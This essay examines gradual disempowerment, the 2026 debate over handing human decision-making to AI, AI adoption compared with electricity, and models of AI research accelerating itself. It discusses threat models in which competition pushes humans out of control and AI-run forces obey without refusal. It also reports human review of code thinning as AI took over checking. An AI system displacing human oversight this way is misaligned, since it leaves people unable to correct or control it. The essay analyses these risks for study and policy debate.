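*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need of economies and governments for human work. The paper observes that both serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that they can't function without human work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

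In their everyday example, people can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and because customers earn money by working. If AI does most of the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Governments also depend on people for taxes, which come mostly from citizens' work, and for soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Even a dictator has to keep the police loyal. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and if AI also ran its police and army, nobody in them would refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

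Culture has had a similar limit. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

People can be removed from decisions even if no AI rebels and each system does exactly what its owner asks. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officers fears a rival that doesn't. People who resist the change lose their positions to people who accept it. Aligning each AI system with its owner's intentions is therefore not enough to prevent this.

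One institution could be used to correct another. If AI takes people's wages, for example, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state, because citizens who once paid for the government would depend on it for their living. The government would then have more power over them and less need for them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy does. In the absolute kind, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment could be mistaken for success, since growth would be high and elections would continue.

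The evidence from rentier states is suggestive but limited. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Pensioners do little paid work in any rich country, yet governments court their votes. These cases show that rights can outlast the economic need that helped create them. But Norwegians still staff their own army and courts, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested whether such rights would survive if almost nobody's work was needed.

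### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026 AI companies began to argue about this in public. On October 22 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard. OpenAI published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own. Ball imagined a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can, even with AI's help. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to hand over control to the AI. If this happened everywhere, the market might come to serve machines more than people. Ball thinks many people in the industry quietly expect this future, and he calls their expectation the silent consensus.

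His remedies include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*. The article objects that this would create a government-run monopoly, presumably with OpenAI inside it.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls the same outlook "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to AI. An employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other once superintelligence existed. Scott Alexander, whom she quotes, would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She had spent only three weeks in San Francisco, so her essay is better evidence that people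 hold this belief than of how many do.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on November 25 that, according to unnamed sources, some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei's remark from February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, although Amodei had said elsewhere that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well.

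Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have also promised faster and better decisions. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi found the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

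Amodei also accused his critics of confusing government by AI with automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he called some of the industry's talk about human control "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because the same companies keep releasing products that automate more work. Meta and OpenAI, whose leaders had publicly opposed handing control to AI, do stand to gain if the public sees Anthropic as the company that wants machines in charge.

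The distinction shows that Amodei doesn't want AI to govern, but it doesn't resolve the concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues, because in their account nobody ever decides to hand over government. People automate one task after another, each for a good reason, until politicians depend on AI to draft laws and explain them. Amodei accepts that society may need to limit some automation, especially AI that builds its own successors and deployments that destroy jobs too quickly. A company that adopted these limits alone would risk losing customers to competitors that didn't.

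OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30 by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI and praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. This praise is hard to reconcile with Ball's lecture, in which competition leads owners to give up control. thezvi argues that every alternative to handing over control to AI is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI. He may be too quick to rule out the others, but neither OpenAI's praise of competition nor Amodei's appeal to democracy explains how people would keep control once giving it up became profitable.

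### Testing the comparison

The Soviet Union had no private companies but still handled dangerous technology badly, which suggests that profit is not the root of the problem. It signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Rivalry with other states was enough to make the Soviet government reckless. This counts against Couldry's title more than against Kulveit and colleagues, who include competition between states among the causes they identify.

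The economic system may still affect how fast the change comes. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages and leaves the government to support them. A state that owned the company would get the savings but also have to support the workers, so it would have less reason to hurry.

Companies also resemble superhuman machines only up to a point. A heading in thezvi's *AI #189* reads "Corporations Are Not Superintelligences". Companies consist of people who think at human speed and can refuse orders or talk to journalists. A company can't copy its best engineer a million times, and a court can break it up. O'Reilly's comparison is therefore good evidence that an organisation can pursue a bad proxy while everyone in it does their job, but poor evidence about how hard it would be to stop a system that people could neither understand nor outwit. Even companies can be hard to restrain,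 though. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes.

People who hold the wide view also disagree about competition. O'Reilly thinks Amazon can sell its customers' attention because it faces too little competition, so he favours rules that make it easier to switch to a rival. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the danger comes from strong competition, which punishes any company that keeps people in charge. Calling both problems misalignment hides the fact that more rivals would help with the first and could worsen the second.

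The word "alignment" can also cover too much. Kulveit and colleagues define it as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. But humans want different things, and a factory owner in 1820 might have thought Britain well aligned when his weavers would have disagreed. If every outcome that somebody dislikes counts as misalignment, the term explains nothing and makes political disputes over who should get what sound technical.

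The theory is more useful where it makes testable claims. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation becomes. If those figures rose for years while governments remained as responsive to voters as before, that responsiveness would seem to depend less on needing people than Kulveit and colleagues believe. Wages alone would be a poor test, because in one simple model they describe, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

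## Whether AI is spreading as earlier technologies did

AI could make people economically unnecessary only after it had taken over most of their work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity, which took about forty years to transform American factories. The reasons electricity took so long and early figures on AI's spread both help in judging whether AI will be as slow.

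### Why electric motors took forty years

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in the early 1880s. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reported that in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent. He wrote that people in 1900 might well have seen dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics, as the economist Robert Solow had said of computers in 1987. Warren Devine (1983) reported that electric motors made up about 78 per cent of driving capacity by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used them.

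Factory layout caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how owners first added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came later, when every machine got its own motor. Without heavy shafts, a factory could have lighter walls and a single storey, with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Staff could also alter one department without stopping the others. But these changes usually required a new building, and an owner whose old plant still worked would lose money by replacing it.

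Output in American manufacturing, relative to the labour and capital that went into it, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. David and Wright attribute this to other changes as well as electricity. Large regional utilities had made power cheaper. The First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. The forty years therefore reflect American conditions as well as the technology, so the figure does not simply carry over to AI.

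Some economists thought computers were already spreading too fast to be compared with electric motors. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) responds that the two spread at similar rates. Motors attached to individual machines increased their share of factory power by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers increased their share of the work done by business equipment by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. The match is less exact than it looks, because the computer figure counts better quality as growth and its last five years are extrapolated. David also expected productivity to recover once companies had reorganised around computers, and American productivity did grow faster for about a decade from the mid-1990s.

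AI has one advantage over both because a company can run it on computers and networks it already owns, without waiting for a building to wear out. The company still has to change jobs, procedures and responsibilities, and David attributed much of the delay to such changes.

### How often progress jumps

One slow technology can't show how often technologies break with their own trends. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, is an attempt to count such breaks. The group last substantially updated it in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, was among its main authors.

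AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of at least 100 years "large", and called them "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make them unmistakable.

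AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty contained at least one jump equal to ten years or more of progress. Twelve, or 32 per cent, contained a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these. But AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8 per cent of the 50.

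AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per unit weight of explosive, but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A leap in one ability may therefore barely affect the economic trend, but it can still change the world, as nuclear weapons did in the hands of a few governments.

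Progress in AI itself looked fairly smooth in this study. The best chess programs overtook the world champion between 1984 and 2018, but they never made ten years' worth of progress at once. Neither did AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current AI boom in 2012, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

A technology can also change the rate of progress without causing a jump. Around the time printing arrived, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Industrialisation similarly sped up growth across the whole economy. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person grew by about 0.05 per cent a year from 1000 to 1820, and by about 1.2 per cent a year from then to the end of the twentieth century. That change cut its doubling time from nearly 1,400 years to less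 than 60.

History contains at least one break in long-run growth, the Industrial Revolution, and people who lived through its start would have struggled to see it in annual figures. On Robert Allen's figures, British output per worker grew by only about 0.6 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840, which economists would now call stagnation. Ordinary growth in the 2020s therefore can't rule out a similar break. But a break that takes generations would also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, which only a much faster one would refute.

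### People, firms and profits

Individuals have taken up AI faster than they took up the PC or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, that about 55 per cent of working-age American adults used generative AI. About 20 per cent used a PC three years after IBM launched its first, and about 30 per cent used the internet at a similar stage.

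These figures count anyone who uses the technology at all. The same survey estimated that American workers used generative AI for slightly less than 6 per cent of their working hours. That is closer to David's measure, which was the share of power in use rather than the share of factories with a motor. By this comparison, AI in 2025 had spread about as far as electric motors had in 1899. Motors took 15 years from their first use in a factory to reach that level, while generative AI took three.

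Figures for firms need more care because the US Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the figure became about 18 per cent. If the two series are joined, the new wording makes adoption appear to almost double in a few weeks. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

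The share of American firms using AI has grown by 6 percentage points a year. If that pace held, half of them would use it by about 2031. Electric motors gained a little over 2 points a year between 1899 and 1919. The two measures differ, because the Census counts a firm that uses AI only to write an advertisement the same as one that has rebuilt itself around the technology. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that AI is spreading more slowly than electricity did.

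The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Individuals can start using AI without most of the delays that slow a firm down, and a firm profits from AI only if it saves more than it spends on reorganising. So most AI users were bound to appear before most of the profits, whichever view of AI is right.

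Even a productive technology may not raise profits for long. If every law firm can draft contracts in half the time, competition will lower the price of contracts, and clients will get most of the benefit. McKinsey also asked only whether there was an effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1 per cent of profits to 10 per cent would give the same answer. The flat 37 per cent is thus weak evidence that AI isn't working, though it counts against claims that AI is already transforming most businesses.

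### Faster code, and what follows it

Programmers adopted AI early, so software shows what happens once a profession has adopted it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of the Python functions that American developers published. The larger questions are how much more work programmers finish with AI and whether anybody uses that work.

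*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before it joins the main program. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

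The researchers used the tools' logs to find when each developer started using AI. They compared that person's output before and after, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone at once, such as pressure from management.

Monthly pull requests per active developer took ten months to rise from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier figure. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. About 12 per cent came when a developer first used the tools, and most of the rest built up with further use. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. AI fairly clearly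 raises output, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the researchers could not distinguish the smaller gain from zero. Old software may limit the gains from AI much as old factory buildings limited the gains from electric motors, but the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which could explain some of the difference.

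Code review soon became the slow part. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also looked less closely, commenting on 21 per cent of pull requests, down from 39 per cent. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring about obvious faults but is little evidence about security flaws or code that becomes difficult to maintain after a few years.

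*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines stages of work closer to the customer, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption may have been using AI privately.

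Early tools that completed a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and produced only 30 per cent more finished releases.

Customers responded even less. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's store, on Google's or among Chrome browser extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't discovered them yet.

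They explain the shrinking gains with a simple model. At each stage, people add their own work to whatever the previous stage produces. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and people do no more work than before, their fitted model implies that the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 43 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 59 per cent, because people could not test, combine and approve it any faster. Code passes through five such stages before release, so even unlimited code would increase releases by only about 9 per cent.

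The agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice that ceiling. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also doing some of the later work. This is the most important qualification to the idea of human bottlenecks, because better AI can remove a bottleneck as well as be slowed by one. The company that He and colleagues studied moved most of its first line of checking to AI within months.

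That outcome supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a faster tool does not speed up an organisation by the same amount. But they also expected people to spend more and more of their time supervising AI, whereas here human supervision became less thorough as AI produced more. The outcome looks more like the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people who insist on checking everything make a target harder to meet.

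The two studies differ on why gains grew over time. In their study, He and colleagues link the growth to accumulated use, but they could not separate this from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These developers' gains levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Every new profession will need time to learn if practice explains most of the gain, but if better models explain it, rapid invention will shorten the later stages that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to remain slow.

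Delay may also explain some of the gap between code and releases. Demirer and colleagues measured the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and many programs take longer than that to finish. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest gains could be.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked what national statistics would show if computing were about to cause an economic singularity, his term for growth that accelerates without any obvious limit. He circulated *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2015 and published a revised version in 2021. His answer depends on how easily the products of computing can replace other things.

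Suppose computing and other fast-improving goods grow by 10 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent. If people spend a tenth of their money on the first group, the economy grows by 1.9 per cent. If that share rises to nine tenths, it grows by 9.1 per cent. The share will rise only if people readily swap other purchases for the goods that are getting cheaper. If they prefer to spend the savings on nursing or housing, the slow sectors will come to make up most of the economy and hold back growth.

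On the supply side, let *s* be the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software. Leaving aside other improvements, growth in output is roughly

*s* × growth of capital + (1 − *s*) × growth of labour.

With a fixed workforce and capital growing by 5 per cent a year, output grows by 2 per cent if *s* is 0.4 and by 4.5 per cent if *s* is 0.9. Faster growth then allows more investment in capital. As capital accumulates, *s* rises if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers, is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. Demirer and colleagues' model of software has an elasticity of 0.25, well within the range where people remain necessary. But they fitted it to early tools that only completed lines of code, and an estimate from one industry can't establish the figure for a whole economy.

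Nordhaus found that most of his tests pointed away from a singularity, and that the others were not moving fast enough to suggest one was near. Rough versions of four of them give a mixed picture for the United States today:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent evidence | Does it point that way? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | Output per hour has grown by about 2 to 3 per cent a year, compared with about 3.1 per cent in 1950–72 | No |
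| Capital takes a rising share of income | Labour's share of business income fell to about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Yes, but the decline began around 2000 |
| Computing makes up more of the capital stock | The four largest cloud companies planned to invest about $700 billion in 2026 | Yes |
| Fast-improving goods take a rising share of spending | Housing, health care and other slow-improving services still take much of household spending | No |

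The comparison with 1950–72 uses the growth rates that David reported. The two positive signs, soaring investment and a falling labour share, are weaker evidence than the first negative one, the lack of accelerating productivity. Companies invest based on what they hope to earn, and investment also soared during the railway booms of the nineteenth century. The labour share can fall because unions weaken or competition declines. Accelerating productivity would be much harder to explain without a real change in technology.

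These tests all work poorly as warnings because national statistics reflect AI only after firms have used it widely enough to change total output. If AI became able to do most office work next month, every row of the table could look the same for a year or more.

### What a break would look like

The economic evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor. But it supports their predicted order of events better than their estimate that the change will take decades, because firms are adopting AI at least as fast as factories adopted electric motors.

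Adoption figures have little bearing on what happens inside AI companies, because one company could use AI to speed up its own research while 78 per cent of American firms used none. Low adoption doesn't limit misuse either, because misuse doesn't depend on how fast firms reorganise.

A break in the economic trend would require much larger numbers. If output per hour normally grows by 2 per cent a year, a jump of ten years on AI Impacts' measure would mean growth of 24 per cent in a single year. That test is too strict, since industrialisation would have failed it. A more useful threshold is productivity growth of more than 5 per cent a year, which American factories reached in the 1920s. If the whole economy grew that fast in productivity for three or four years, without a recession just before to inflate the figures, AI would be doing to every industry at once what electricity did to manufacturing.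 If capital's share of income also rose by several percentage points in those years, Nordhaus's supply-side route would become a serious possibility.

Software should give an earlier signal. One sign would be releases growing as fast as commits, along with rising use of new programs. Another would be gains in old code as large as those in new code. Both would mean that people were becoming less of a bottleneck in the industry where AI is most advanced, probably years before the national accounts showed it.

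## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

A frontier developer can use a better model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. The claim that AI will break with past trends therefore depends mainly on whether AI speeds up research inside a few companies.

AI already helps with AI research. According to a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers expect this to lead to full automation, while others see only "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so a feedback loop alone proves little. The dispute is about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

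### A model of the loop

Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let *R* be the amount of research. In a common economic model, the growth rate of *S* is

*R*^λ × *S*^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate; if λ is lower, the growth rate less than doubles, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed amount of research, growth slows as *S* rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

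Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that *R* rises in proportion to *S* because better software gets more work out of the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ − β), so growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. The table is based on the assumptions that β = 1 and that the first doubling of *S* takes six months.

| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
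| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 123% | 100% | 87% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 39 months | 6 months | Under 2 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 15 years | 5 years | 3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and a modest difference in λ determines whether that change is very fast or slow. At λ = 1.2, the formula gives infinite growth after about four years. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, but that point can't be calculated from the formula itself.

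### Scarce chips and slow experiments

AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubled but the number of chips did not, each researcher could run only half as many experiments.

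A forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives computing power a weight of about two thirds in AI research. On that assumption, doubling the number of researchers alone multiplies *R* by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The effective value of λ falls by two thirds, from 1.2 to 0.4, and each doubling takes about 50 per cent longer than the last.

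Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works best if researchers can learn what they need from small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that they often can't. That research estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. If many improvements help only in large training runs, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would soon gain little from further improvements.

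Another explanation for that pattern is that companies expected more chips each year, so they looked for algorithms that would suit bigger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different improvements and find them. Past data can't show whether they would, because no leading developer has ever had to stop adding chips.

The supply of chips isn't fixed either, because a better model brings in revenue that can pay for more of them. But this loop is slower, since it requires building factories and data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

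Training time is a separate limit on acceleration. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, training a new leading model takes about three months. That is longer than the tenth doubling would take at λ = 1.2. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay in its model, as well as the possibility that only part of each gain survives the whole development process. Eth and Davidson expect training runs to get shorter as algorithms improve.

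In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord proves that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. But finite growth could still be extremely fast. If a new generation arrived every three months and improved on the last by a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, then 16, AI would become about a thousand times better in a year. Ord's result therefore offers little reassurance to anyone worried about gains of that size.

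### What the published estimates compare

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from history. When software improves at a steady rate, the effect of extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research. A ratio above 1 means fully automated research would accelerate.

Eth and Davidson apply this method to several fields, including image recognition. The computing power needed to run a leading image recognition program at a given standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort in the field took longer than 15 months to double, the ratio was above 1. Across the fields they consider, Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and that fully automated research would probably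 accelerate even without new chips.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and a chance of about 20 per cent that more than ten years of progress would. Both figures assume that AI can already do every part of AI research, so neither is a forecast of when the acceleration would begin.

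Eth and Davidson measured research effort by counting researchers, which is a serious weakness because the researchers also had many more chips each year. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from extra computing power, in which case the true ratio is lower. Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and computing power. They estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. That makes the ratio about 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

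They also ask whether the loop is strong enough today, while people still do much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, a 4.5-point gain would have to double the research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

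The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little proven effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, and engineering is only part of research effort. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A gain of 2 times would be about 4 per cent per point.

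The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year when gains from every stage of development are included. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, and a gain of 9 per cent would already exceed it. An average since early 2025 may also hide a recent rise. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is best read as evidence that the loop fell short of the threshold in the recent past, by a margin that a few plausible corrections could remove.

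The two main estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether partial automation is already enough for AI research to accelerate itself.

### Two measures of AI progress

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Progress was still faster than before after a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also showed faster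 progress, with a doubling time of about four months.

In May 2026, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A model that passes nearly all of them could have a true horizon of 20 hours or 200. METR's chart, the best-known one of AI progress, therefore can't show whether progress accelerated after the spring of 2026, when AI was taking over more of the research.

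Epoch AI's index can keep rising after AI has mastered any one test. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. It then reached 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. So progress sped up once and has been steady since.

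Self-improvement is a poor explanation for the change in 2024, which came before companies had useful coding agents. The pace then held steady even though AI companies kept adding chips and staff, which counts against the idea that AI research is already accelerating itself. But if ideas were becoming harder to find, AI's help may have prevented a slowdown. The steady pace is therefore consistent with either a weak self-improvement effect or a strong one that only just offset the growing difficulty.

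### The September 2026 warning

On September 28, 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper warning governments to prepare for an "intelligence explosion". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The researchers use the term for a period in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, so a reader can accept the warning and still reject an explosion in that stricter sense.

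GovAI's paper summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, relies partly on AI companies' own reports. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

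The companies chose what to measure, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. OpenAI's agents also relied on more human help than the company's description suggests. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully.

Even an accurate figure for the share of research work that is automated doesn't show how much faster research has become. Suppose AI does a quarter of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The job takes three quarters as long, so it goes only a third faster. If AI does half the work, the speed doubles, and if it does 90 per cent, the speed rises tenfold. Most of the speedup comes when AI does nearly all the work, so a rising share of automated work could have little visible effect for years and then a large one.

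This fits Anthropic's finding that its pace of progress has not undergone a sustained doubling. On this calculation, Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent would give a speed-up of about 1.35 times, although AI also helps people with the rest of the work. The finding does not rule out a smaller increase, such as 50 per cent.

Other figures from Anthropic measure activity more than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reports that the average engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But much of that code may do nothing to improve a model. The post's comparison of research decisions is more relevant. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so half the time. That suggests better judgement on individual decisions, though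 a research project requires a long series of them.

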